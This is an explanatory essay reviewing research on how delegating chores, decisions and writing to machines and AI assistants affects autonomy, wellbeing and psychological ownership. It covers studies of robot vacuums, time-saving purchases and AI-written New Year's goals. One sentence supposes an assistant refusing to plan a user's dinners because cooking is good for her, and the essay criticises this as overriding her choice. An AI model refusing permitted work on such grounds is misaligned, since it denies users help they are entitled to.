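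This test was even smaller than the household study, and the researchers were testing their own invention. They sensibly left out the first three days with Hotzenplotz to reduce the effect of novelty, but two people had used it only on those days, so most of the comparisons rest on six people. Mood did not differ significantly between the grinders. The researchers attributed this to a short questionnaire and a small sample. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the crank made no difference to mood.

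Added power doesn't suit everyone either. Rotterdam School of Management describes a study of 338 Dutch students who were asked to consider buying a new bicycle with a free battery pack. Those who saw themselves as serious cyclists were much more likely to decline the battery. An electric bicycle, which is the Siegen team's example of automation from below, leaves the pedalling to the rider. The motor removes a nuisance for someone cycling to a lecture, but people who cycle as a sport do it partly for the effort.

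### Seven things to gain or lose

People may lose different things when a machine takes over activities other than making coffee. *Responsible Automation* (2024), a paper by researchers in Munich and Norway, describes six psychological losses that earlier work had mostly treated separately, and adds a seventh dimension, time, which people usually expect to gain. The researchers asked 122 people in German-speaking countries to imagine a machine that did a whole task once they pressed start. The tasks were gardening, cleaning the toilet, cooking, paperwork and body care. Participants rated each dimension from 1 (losing) to 7 (gaining), with 4 meaning neither.

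| Dimension | What it means | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Feeling responsible for the result | 2.70 |
| Competence | Feeling capable, learning, being proud of the result | 2.78 |
| Reflection | Thinking about the activity and gaining insight | 2.79 |
| Transparency | Knowing what is happening and why | 2.84 |
| Meaning | Finding the activity meaningful | 2.94 |
| Autonomy | Creative freedom and doing things one's own way | 3.57 |
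| Time | Having more time for other things | 5.54 |

Automating an activity can make people reflect on it less. For example, someone whose heating turns itself down when everyone goes out no longer has to think about it, so she may forget to turn the heating down when she stays somewhere without such a system. People may also check a result less carefully when they no longer feel responsible for it. If an automatic cellar light keeps going off too early, they may start tricking the motion detector, which is a fairly clear sign that they resent having the decision made for them.

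Autonomy was the mildest of the six losses and the one people disagreed about most. The wording may be part of the reason. As the researchers acknowledge, "creative freedom" could mean freedom in how one cooks, which a cooking machine reduces, or freedom from having to cook, which it increases. Neither meaning quite matches Deci and Ryan's definition of autonomy, so the score of 3.57 is weak evidence of whether people would endorse handing the task over.

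People expected the biggest loss to be meaning when a machine took over gardening, and transparency when it took over paperwork, which included paying bills. Ruth might not miss paying the electricity bill but still mind no longer knowing what her household spends. People were keen to automate toilet cleaning (6.04 out of 7) and fairly keen to automate paperwork (4.84), but on balance they would rather keep cooking (3.49) and body care (3.38) for themselves. When the researchers asked for one task that nobody should automate, the most common answers involved dealing with or caring for other people, and some participants mentioned choosing a present.

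These are predictions about imaginary machines, and people may be wrong about what they would miss. The researchers also drew up the list of seven dimensions from their reading, without a systematic procedure, so the number seven has no special significance. The list is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular task than for measuring harm. For instance, a low rating for responsibility might be a concern for a surgeon but a relief for someone who has to clean a toilet.

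The same paper includes an experiment with a real machine. The researchers asked 57 people to clean a marked area of a room in ten minutes. Thirty used an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and 27 used a robot that had various settings in a phone app. The robot group felt less competent, much less responsible for the result, and less autonomous. Going by the paper's test statistics, their autonomy was about one standard deviation lower, which is a large difference. (The effect sizes printed in the paper are smaller, but they appear to be standard deviations reported under the wrong name.)

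The robot group had not chosen the robot, which may explain why their result seems to contradict that of the coffee households. The researchers assigned it at random, then had participants stand outside the marked area and watch it for ten minutes without stepping in. One of the statements participants rated was about feeling that they were doing what they wanted, and few people want to watch a vacuum cleaner for ten minutes. At home they could have started it and left the room. Even so, nine of the 27 told the interviewer that they had felt fully autonomous, some because they could set up the robot as they liked.

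### Machines people choose and machines they are given

Choice also protects people because those who would lose most from a machine tend not to buy it. de Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023), in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, asked 1,004 Swiss adults how meaningful they found manual tasks such as cooking and cleaning. Those who found them more meaningful were less interested in products that did the work for them. The link was weak and explained about 1 percent of the variation in preferences. Over 8,000 owners of a cooking machine also found manual tasks less meaningful than the Swiss public did (4.29 against 4.69 out of 7), although owning the machine may have changed how they felt about cooking.

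To test whether finding a task meaningful affects product preferences, de Bellis and colleagues asked 728 North Americans to recall a manual task that either had or had not been meaningful to them, then showed them a vacuum cleaner or a lawn mower. When the description said the product did all the work, people who had recalled a meaningful task rated it lower than the others did (5.01 out of 7, against 5.56). When the product left part of the work to the user, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study did not measure wellbeing, but it suggests that households that buy robots are not a random sample, and that the average owner may lose less than a survey of the general public would predict.

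When a factory installs robots, the employer has usually made the choice, and employees who liked the old way of working can't simply keep to it. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on how many industrial robots each of 14 industries had added. An industry in trouble might both buy robots and treat its workers badly, which would make the effects of robots look worse than they are. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted how many robots each industry added from the number that the same industry had added in other countries.

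They found that workers in industries that added more robots reported less meaning and less autonomy. Doubling the growth in robots went with a fall of 0.9 percent in meaning and 1 percent in autonomy. The results for competence and relatedness were also negative but less reliable. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scales are artificial, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A 1 percent fall from the average is half a point, or a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny for any one worker.

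Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' article explaining the study to a general audience, estimates a larger fall in autonomy, 7.5 percent, if food and drink makers went from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car industry's 629. The researchers multiplied 1 percent by 7.5, the increase relative to the starting number. But their model measures robots on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 is roughly three doublings, so a fall of about 3 percent, or 1 percent per doubling, seems more likely.

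The average loss of autonomy came entirely from workers doing repetitive tasks, while those who worked with computers lost none. Brookings suggests that the computer users were probably controlling or overseeing the robots. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about it, and some of them may have done unrelated work such as accounting. The researchers know only how many robots each industry had, not whether a given worker worked near one. In the 2021 survey, robots were associated with more autonomy. Workers may have adapted by then, or the result may reflect the pandemic and a sample with far more graduates.

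Nikolova and colleagues also define autonomy more narrowly than Deci and Ryan do. They measured whether workers could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed, not whether workers endorsed what they were doing. Employers usually decide on robots, but the surveys did not record whether anyone had consulted the workers, so the study can't separate the effect of having a robot imposed from the effect of the robot itself. Comparing it with the coffee studies doesn't settle the matter either, because the two settings differ in too many other ways.

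When someone else brings in a machine, some workers can gain while others lose. Nikolova and colleagues recount a 2012 study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. The assistants, who used to find the medicines themselves, were left loading them into the robot. They no longer needed to know where everything went, and the robot guided where they put each item. The technicians gained from the robot's frequent breakdowns because only they were allowed to fix it, even when the assistants knew how.

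## What is gained by handing over unwanted tasks

The pharmacists liked their hospital's robot because it left them more time to advise patients. An assistant that does people's paperwork could help them at home in much the same way. Some experimental evidence supports this, since people were in a better mood after paying to save time than after buying themselves something. But the benefit seems small, and a much larger trial in Kenya did not find it. People also don't always want to hand over the tasks they would be better off without.

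### The case for convenience

Suppose Ruth spends an hour every Sunday evening paying bills, chasing a refund and rescheduling a dentist's appointment. She does it only to avoid late fees and angry letters. If an assistant does all this while she reads to her children, she swaps an hour of acting under pressure for an hour of something she values, which would be a gain in autonomy under self-determination theory.

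She may feel better during the rest of the week too. People with too much to do can feel rushed even while doing something they like. Taking three jobs off a list of nine could make the other six feel manageable, which would help her sense of competence. The assistant only has to do the three jobs well enough that she can stop thinking about them.

Few people would feel diminished if they never reset a password again, and a lot of daily life is closer to that than to making coffee. Delegation can easily sound like a loss when the example is an activity like coffee making, which people can enjoy for its own sake.

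Ashley Whillans, a behavioural scientist at Harvard Business School who has done much of the research on this question, thinks part of the benefit is a feeling of control. The Inquirer's *Buying back time can buy peace* quotes her as saying that people who pay to save time feel more in control of their lives, and that this "sense of autonomy boosts well-being". She uses "autonomy" more loosely than Deci and Ryan do. Ruth gets more done but is no freer if her boss fills the saved hour with more work. Wajcman argues in *Pressed for Time* that choosing how to allocate one's time is central to a positive idea of freedom, but that how much control people have over their time depends largely on their circumstances and money.

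### Paying to avoid chores

Before AI assistants could act for people, delegating a chore usually meant paying someone, so the closest evidence comes from research on buying time. In 2017, Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues published surveys of more than 6,000 adults in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States. The researchers report in their own Behavioral Scientist article, *To Promote Happiness, Choose Time Over Money*, that people who spent money to save time were more satisfied with their lives. In her doctoral thesis from the same year, *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans reports that the link held after controlling for income, age, gender and marital status. Feeling short of time also reduced happiness less among people who bought time.

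Surveys can't rule out that contented people are more likely to hire cleaners. The researchers therefore gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends. Participants had to spend the money on something that would save them time one weekend and on a material item for themselves the other. MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017) mentions polo shirts and wine among the material purchases. After each purchase, the researchers phoned participants to ask how they felt.

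People's positive emotion averaged 4.00 after they saved time and 3.71 after they bought an object. *UX Happiness Insights*, the blog post that reports these figures, calls the difference an 8 percent boost, although a percentage doesn't mean much on a mood scale with no natural zero. People also reported less negative emotion and less stress after saving time. Whillans attributes part of the benefit to feeling less pressed for time.

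The experiment is decent evidence that spending forty dollars to save time can improve people's mood more than spending it on shopping. It doesn't show how delegating a chore compares with doing it, because participants never had a weekend when they kept the money and did the chore themselves. Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness* adds that the most popular time-saving purchase was takeaway food. Takeaway saves cooking but is also a treat, so the food itself may explain some of the better mood.

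A later survey suggests that the everyday difference is very small. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan from the company Happy Money. The 47 percent who bought time in a typical month scored 0.10 of a standard deviation higher than the rest on a combined measure of mood and life satisfaction. This means that a randomly chosen person who bought time would be happier than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 times in 100. The gap in scores between people who gave to charity and people who didn't was about twice as large. Among people with similar incomes, the difference linked to buying time was even smaller than 0.10 and fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. Lok and Dunn argue that small effects can matter when people make such decisions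 repeatedly, which could well apply to an assistant that saves someone ten minutes several times a day.

### A larger trial in Nairobi

A much larger experiment was less encouraging. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, recruited working mothers in Kibera, a very poor settlement in Nairobi. The women did about 40 hours each of paid and unpaid work a week. For three weeks, one group got vouchers for prepared meals or laundry, another got the same value in cash, and a control group got neither. In pilot studies, women in Kibera had said they disliked these chores and would very much like the services.

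The vouchers reduced the women's unpaid work. On a scale from −3 (decreased a lot) to 3 (increased a lot), women given vouchers rated the change at −2.27 on average, and women given cash rated it at −0.67. Whillans and West had predicted that the vouchers would also improve wellbeing, and by more than the cash did. But in the final survey, which 1,070 women answered, all three groups were happier and less stressed than at the start, by about the same amount. The wellbeing results were 41 times more likely under a statistical model in which the groups didn't differ than under one in which they did.

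Several things could explain this. The researchers paid women in the control group for answering surveys, which raised their income by 14 percent, so the group was not a pure comparison. The vouchers covered only three weeks, and the women who received them had to collect the meals and carry the laundry back and forth. People who earn a dollar or two a day also have more urgent worries than laundry. An exploratory analysis suggested that the vouchers lowered stress during those three weeks by reducing unpaid work, but this is weak evidence because the groups' stress levels did not differ overall. These women had far more unwanted work than most people who use assistants, and removing much of it had no clear effect on their happiness.

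### Too much help

In a passage quoted by VICE, the 2017 paper also warned that people who spend too much on time-saving services might "infer that they are unable to handle any daily tasks" and feel less in control. In terms of self-determination theory, this possible effect is mainly a worry about competence.

Guilt can also spoil the relief, as Whillans found in the last experiment of the thesis. Harvard Business Review (2020) describes a similar problem among owners of machines that do housework, who worried about seeming lazy. Human-like features, such as a name for the vacuum cleaner, were likely to make people feel guiltier. An assistant with a name and a friendly manner might do the same.

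### Where the saved time goes

Getting rid of a chore may be pleasant in itself, but the value of the time saved depends on how people use it. According to Harvard Magazine, Whillans has found that people get used to repeated time-saving purchases and enjoy them less. The advice is to fill the saved hour or two with something they would otherwise have no time for. Ruth can do this fairly easily when she pays for a takeaway, because she can see that her evening is free. An assistant on a monthly subscription may save her six minutes in the morning and four after lunch, and she may never notice the free time.

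Even people who spend the time well may not report being happier. In *The duration of daily activities has no impact*, Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) studied people's happiness from moment to moment and found that spending longer on happier activities did not raise reported happiness overall, either among students or in a more varied international sample. Similarly, in Kibera, extra time for paid work or socialising did not predict how much women benefited from the vouchers. Henwood and colleagues think the tools researchers use to measure happiness may be partly at fault. If people's answers hardly reflect how long a good experience lasted, surveys would underestimate the benefit of having more time for it.

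*Positive time use* points out that people don't seem to feel less rushed, even though technology lets them do things more quickly. A likely reason is that people take on more, or others expect more of them, when each task takes less time. If everyone's assistant can write a polite letter in seconds, Ruth may simply get more polite letters. The research on bought time can't settle whether this will happen, because hiring a cleaner doesn't cause other people to create more housework for you.

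### Which tasks people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about what they would hand to an AI agent. The researchers wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly chosen task from every area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Participants were also asked what they would pay for a monthly subscription.

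| Area of life | One of the five tasks | Average preference (0 to 4) | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $3 |
| Communication | Drafting messages | 2.37 | $5 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 | $5 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 | $5 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 | $5 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 | $8.99 |
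| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 | $5 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 | $5 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 | $2 |

Most people wanted to share the work. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 15 percent of the ratings, and none of it in 16 percent. People also disagreed more than can be seen from the averages. In personal finance, 17 percent of the ratings were for handing over everything and almost 19 percent for handing over nothing.

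Communication came second, but its five tasks also included translation, summarising meetings, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service, so the category's average doesn't show how people feel about delegating a condolence note to a colleague. Tasks averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare them individually.

Trust in the AI was a strong predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With the other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.473 of a point more automation. Someone who trusted the agent completely would therefore want almost two points more automation than someone who didn't trust it at all. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a much weaker link. Each extra point of worry was associated with wanting 0.077 of a point less automation,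 a difference of about 0.3 between people who weren't worried at all and people who were extremely worried.

The figure for fulfilment may be too low, though. Wheeler and colleagues' model also controlled for how much people wanted the AI to take the lead, which is close to how much they wanted it to do. If Ruth wants the assistant to play a smaller part because she would miss the activity, some of her reluctance may show up in the model as a view about who should lead. Participants also said how they felt about doing each task and why they would or wouldn't want it automated, with tedium, stress and enjoyment among the possible reasons. The paper doesn't report those answers, so we can't tell whether people mostly wanted to get rid of tasks they disliked.

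Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want to keep authority over important decisions. They call this "bounded autonomy", referring to limits on the AI's autonomy rather than the user's. One participant wanted the agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But when the researchers coded 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, only 8.8 percent explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. About 66 percent asked for help or collaboration, and 48 percent asked for the AI to carry out the task. Some asked for both, but roughly 22 percent wanted the AI to carry out the task and didn't mention working with it.

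The low figure for oversight means the evidence that many people want to keep the final say is weaker than Wheeler and colleagues' emphasis suggests. But it doesn't show that people are happy to go without oversight, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and many may have assumed it would check before spending their money. Respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, and over half used a chatbot at least daily. They all rated imaginary agents, and the survey ended in July 2026, before Muse and Dots were available.

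### What AI is able to take over

Even if people mostly want to delegate tedious tasks, those may not be the tasks that AI does best. In the Munich and Norway survey, respondents most wanted to automate toilet cleaning, which an assistant with a cloud computer and a browser can't do.

There is some evidence of a mismatch at work as well. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well from their own jobs. They then compared the answers with each task's exposure to AI, meaning whether current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot. Tasks in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents counted as exposed. Workers associated these tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and a sense of agency. They more often associated the less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, relationships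 and meeting people in person.

This finding goes against the idea that automation mainly spares people drudgery, but it concerns what AI could affect. A patent doesn't mean an employer has bought anything, and a task can count as exposed when AI only speeds it up. An illustrator who gets rough drafts faster may enjoy the work more. Ranjit and colleagues then used language models to extend the workers' ratings to 10,131 tasks. These simulated ratings are weaker evidence than the workers' own, though the two agreed reasonably well where both existed. They also cite earlier research in which workers were comfortable letting AI handle information but preferred to keep dealing with people themselves, so in this respect at least, what AI can do and what people want to give up seem to match fairly well.

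### Why wanting to delegate a task is not enough

People sometimes overlook help that would do them good. Dunn told CNN (2017) that when the researchers asked 98 working adults in Vancouver how they would spend $40 on a weekend, only 2 percent named something that would save time. Yet people from the same city felt better after spending the money that way in the experiment. Nearly half of more than 800 Dutch millionaires paid for no such help, though they could presumably afford a cleaner.

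The people who most want relief do not reliably gain the most from it. In Lok and Dunn's survey, the link between buying time and happiness was clearer among people who valued money over time (0.13 of a standard deviation) than among those who valued time over money (0.05). They call this result tentative, and they had not registered the analysis in advance. But Whillans and West found something similar in Kibera, where women who especially disliked cooking and laundry did not benefit more from the vouchers.

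People can also want to hand over tasks they would miss. Similarly, the people testing the hand-cranked coffee grinder found it more fulfilling but used the automatic one more often. The effort of a task is obvious when someone is deciding whether to do it, while much of the satisfaction comes later. At six on a Tuesday evening, Ruth might hand over every dinner for the rest of the year. If asked on Sunday, she might want to keep cooking twice a week. Both answers would be sincere, so her response to a survey would depend on when she took it.

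Trust was important in Wheeler and colleagues' results, which is another reason for caution. People who trust an assistant to do a task well have good reason to expect a good result, but their trust doesn't show whether they would miss doing the task. As assistants improve, people will probably trust them with more, including some activities they now enjoy. Whether Ruth gains from delegating one of these depends on how much she benefited from doing it, what she does instead and how long she spends on each.

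If a user has thought it over and wants to stop cooking, her wish is good evidence that delegating the task would not reduce her autonomy, but weaker evidence that she will be more cheerful or feel more capable. An assistant that refused to plan her dinners because cooking was good for her might be right about her mood, but it would be overriding her decision about how to spend her own evenings.

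## Who owns a goal, decision or message that the assistant produced

If Ruth delegates the cooking, she has nothing left to do once dinner is served. With other tasks, she still has to use what the assistant produces. If it writes her a fitness plan, she has to do the running, and if it drafts a condolence note, her colleague will thank her for it. In an experiment with 470 adults, people felt that goals were much less their own when an AI had written them, and two weeks later they had acted on fewer of them. But they couldn't change or refuse those goals, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an assistant that people can argue with.

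### Feeling that something is "mine"

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a goal, text or decision is "mine". Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, note that people can feel this about immaterial things as well as objects. They trace the feeling to three motives, which are roughly wanting to affect the world, to have a sense of who one is, and to have somewhere to feel at home. The feeling doesn't depend on legal ownership. Van Dyne and Pierce, in *Psychological ownership and feelings of possession*, studied it in employees, who can feel that an organisation is theirs without owning any of it.

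People come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it, and knowing it closely. Ruth's curry is hers in all three ways. She decides what goes into it, has spent years getting it right, and knows why she fries the cumin first. A letter that an assistant drafts for her may be hers in only some of these ways. If she can reject the letter but didn't think about what it should say, she controls it but has invested very little in it.

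Autonomy concerns why a person acts, while ownership concerns whether a particular thing feels like hers, so she can have either without the other. Ruth might gladly let an assistant write to the water company about a leak, agree with every word, and not care whether the letter feels like hers. Or she might spend a weekend writing a speech for her husband's boss because her husband will sulk if she refuses. The speech is her own work, but she wrote it under pressure. A goal that started with someone else, such as walking more on a doctor's advice, can also become autonomous once she comes to value it.

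Some evidence suggests that people who use AI can feel less ownership of the result without feeling less autonomous. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens, and had an AI build an app for 240 of them. Half of that group could ask for up to three revisions. People who asked for more revisions felt less ownership of the app, averaging 3.49 out of 5 after one revision and 2.57 after three. Their sense of having had a choice, which is close to autonomy, barely differed.

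Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the people who revised most had started with an app that suited them badly. That seems likely, since participants decided how often to revise. The questions about choice were also not very reliable, which could have hidden a real difference. Still, someone could feel entirely free to keep asking for changes and never get anything that feels like her own.

### Signing the AI's postcard

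In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied ownership of AI writing in July 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves. For the other three they used GPT-3, an early language model, and either edited up to 30 words of its draft, chose one of three drafts, or accepted a single draft. They then posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name.

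Participants mostly thought that the postcards the AI wrote belonged to the AI. Yet for each way of using it, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most of the rest signed the card themselves. People who felt more in control of a card also felt more ownership of it. But editing 30 words of a card meant to be 100 to 200 words long didn't clearly increase their sense of ownership compared with accepting the whole card, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest increase.

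The ownership question asked who the text "should" belong to, so some people may have answered it as a question about fairness. People also sign text written by other humans. In a second study with 96 people, the mismatch between ownership and credit was larger when participants believed that a human ghostwriter, rather than an AI, had written the card.

Later research has found a similar loss of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help lowered people's ownership scores by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalising the help restored about 0.43 points. The kind of text probably matters too. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes research by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than of AI-generated emails. Ruth may well email her condolence note, but her aim is closer to that of someone writing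 a poem.

### Goals for the new year

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ownership matters when people have to act on what the AI wrote, unlike a postcard, which requires nothing more once it is posted. In early 2026, the researchers recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made any New Year's resolutions. Everyone began by writing at least 100 words about the past year, including what had taken up their time and what they had found rewarding or frustrating.

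The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from each person's reflection, in the first person, as though the participant had written them. This group then had to retype the goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

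GPT-5.2's goals met the SMART criteria far better than people's own. Another AI model scored all 1,410 goals, giving GPT-5.2's an average of 4.69 out of 5 and people's own an average of 3.70. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals also clearly preferred GPT-5.2's, but the participants saw the goals differently.

| Participants' ratings (1 to 7) | Own goals | AI's goals | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
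| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For ownership, the two groups' combined standard deviation is about 1.47:

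d = (6.22 − 4.19) ÷ 1.47 = 1.38

Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The AI's advantage in SMART quality was larger still, at 2.26.

Participants were less confident of achieving the AI's goals than others were of achieving their own, even though they thought the AI's goals were somewhat easier. Chi and colleagues had predicted that they would be at least as confident, since a well-defined goal usually looks more achievable. Participants also found the AI's goals no clearer than others found their own, perhaps because people already know what they mean by a vague goal they wrote themselves.

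Two weeks later, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from each group. The researchers first asked them to recall their goals, and those who had written their own remembered them better. Participants then reported whether they had taken any concrete action toward each goal. Of those who had written their own, 72.8 percent reported acting on two or more, compared with 46.6 percent in the AI group.

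The gap in ownership was still large after two weeks, at 5.84 against 4.23. Commitment fell by 0.41 among people who wrote their own goals and by only 0.05 in the AI group. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the AI group's commitment having been too low to fall much further, but it started at about 4.5 out of 7, which left plenty of room. People who write their own goals may instead start out a little too enthusiastic.

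The averages also don't show how much people differed. Ownership scores varied more than twice as much in the AI group as in the other group (standard deviations of 1.90 and 0.86), so some people evidently did feel that the AI's goals were theirs. Nearly half the AI group acted on at least two goals that they'd had no part in wording and that the AI had based on a single short reflection.

### Why the AI's goals did worse

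The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so something about receiving the AI's goals almost certainly caused the difference, but it is much less clear what.

Participants in the AI group couldn't edit, replace or reject a goal. Suppose Ruth had written mostly about her mother's illness. The AI might have given her the goal of phoning her mother every Sunday, even though she wanted to learn to swim instead. With an ordinary assistant, she would say so and get a different goal.

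Chi and colleagues argue that the retyping, if anything, worked against their hypothesis, because it made the AI group put in some effort too. But it could also have lowered that group's motivation. Copying out someone else's resolutions while a computer checks every word is more like writing lines at school than using an assistant, and self-determination theory would predict weak motivation afterwards whoever had written them. No group received goals from a human coach, and none could revise the AI's draft. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of having goals imposed, much as the robot vacuum experiment couldn't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of being ordered to stand and watch it.

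The AI also knew much less about the participants than they knew about themselves. SMART scores measure how well a goal is formulated, so a high-scoring goal can still be wrong for the person. Participants who wrote their own goals could pick something they had been meaning to do for months or had already started, which would make it easier to report some action two weeks later. If poor fit was the main problem, an assistant that knew its users well, or asked them what they wanted, might do much less harm.

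The app experiment gives this explanation some support. Ahmed and colleagues asked everyone three questions about their interests and motives, but passed the answers to the AI for only some participants. Among people who couldn't revise their app, those with a personalised one felt more ownership than those with a generic one (3.49 out of 5, against 2.88), though neither group had done more of the designing. People may feel something is theirs partly because they recognise themselves in it. But this comparison was exploratory, and on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, the AI-built apps did no better than a plain ready-made tracker. Draxler and colleagues also found no benefit from personalising the postcards.

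Chi and colleagues think the loss of ownership explains the loss of motivation. Their main evidence is a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of AI authorship into an indirect part that runs through ownership and a direct part that doesn't. They calculated the indirect part by multiplying the effect of AI authorship on ownership by the link between ownership and the outcome among people in the same group. For commitment, confidence and importance, the indirect part was between 84 and 108 percent of the total effect. (It can exceed 100 percent when the direct part is small and has the opposite sign.) SMART quality explained none of the differences in these outcomes.

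Those percentages aren't decisive, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but couldn't randomly assign how much ownership people felt. Participants also rated ownership and the other outcomes in the same sitting, using some very similar statements. One ownership item concerned a "strong sense of personal connection" to the goals, while the importance item concerned whether a goal reflected "what I truly want". Someone with an unsuitable goal would score low on both, and the effect of poor fit would be counted as an effect of ownership.

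For action, ownership accounted for much less of the effect. The indirect part was 0.41 and the direct part 0.84 (in log-odds, a scale that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes):

share through ownership = 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 0.84) ≈ one third

The estimate of the indirect part is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81. Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so the later action can't have produced the earlier feeling. But a goal that never suited the person could have reduced both ownership and action.

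The experiment also didn't measure autonomy. The closest item was about what people truly wanted, on which the AI's goals scored 4.92 and people's own scored 6.30. This suggests that people endorsed the AI's goals less, which would matter for autonomy, but it is only one item, and nobody asked participants whether they felt pressured. The experiment didn't measure wellbeing either, and a person who drops a goal she never wanted may be no worse off.

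The figures for action are self-reported. Participants who said they had acted had to describe what they did, which probably discouraged them from making things up. But one action in two weeks was enough, so even a small step like buying running shoes would count, and we don't know whether anybody went on to achieve a goal. People may also be more eager to report progress on a resolution they chose than on one a computer gave them.

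Even so, the experiment is good evidence that better wording doesn't make up for having no say in a goal. Chi and colleagues also describe a study by Schimpf and colleagues in which chatbots helped people write their own goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them. Most people who fail to exercise don't seem to lack a measurable target.

### Who loses most

Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about self-efficacy, their general confidence that they can do what they set out to do. Those with low self-efficacy lost more ownership when the AI wrote their goals. Chi and colleagues estimate that people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy lost about 55 percent more than people one standard deviation above it, or roughly 2.5 points compared with 1.6 on the seven-point scale.

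This could be a problem for assistants, because people who doubt themselves may be the most eager to have something else write their plans. The experiment didn't test this, because it assigned people to the AI whether they wanted it or not. Chi and colleagues rely on earlier research for the idea that people with low self-efficacy seek more help. The difference in self-efficacy also explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in ownership beyond what the model already accounted for. Confident people lost a lot of ownership too, so a company could not solve the problem by offering ready-made goals only to them.

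### In the loop but not in charge

The experiment compared writing a goal alone with having no say in it, and most use of assistants falls between the two. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) ran a survey in August 2026 that asked people to describe two things they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Of the 117 people who started the survey, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished.

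Respondents mostly said ownership depended on who had led the work. They felt they owned the result when they had made the decisions, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output, but not when they had merely approved it. One respondent who had reviewed everything reported being "in the loop" but said "I wasn't in charge".

Respondents also disowned work they didn't understand. One who had used AI to write software didn't consider it "my work at all", didn't feel responsible for it, and expected to be annoyed at having to fix the code later. Others disowned writing that didn't sound like them, and one complained that AI emails sound "very vanilla". But some people worked out what they wanted to say by seeing what was wrong with the AI's draft, and felt that the final version was more their own as a result.

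People didn't have to do a task without help to own it. Only 42 percent said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63 percent for the task they didn't own. The rest didn't all think it impossible, since they could also answer "probably yes". But some people couldn't have done it without AI. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw. AI produced the pictures they had in mind, and one felt that the book honoured "my younger self".

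These answers fit the idea that people come to feel they own something by controlling it, investing themselves in it and knowing it well. A writer who spends weeks directing an AI illustrator does plenty of all three without drawing anything. The answers also fit self-determination theory's view that accepting help is compatible with autonomy, though Wei and colleagues asked about ownership, not autonomy.

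The survey can't show that leading the work makes people feel they own it, because people chose which tasks to describe and how to do them. They probably take the lead on work they already care about. One respondent contrasted a task they wanted to own with one they would rather not have had to do. The tasks people didn't feel they owned were often routine emails, formatting and looking things up. Low ownership may be no loss in those cases, just as Ruth has no wish to see an expense claim as an expression of who she is.

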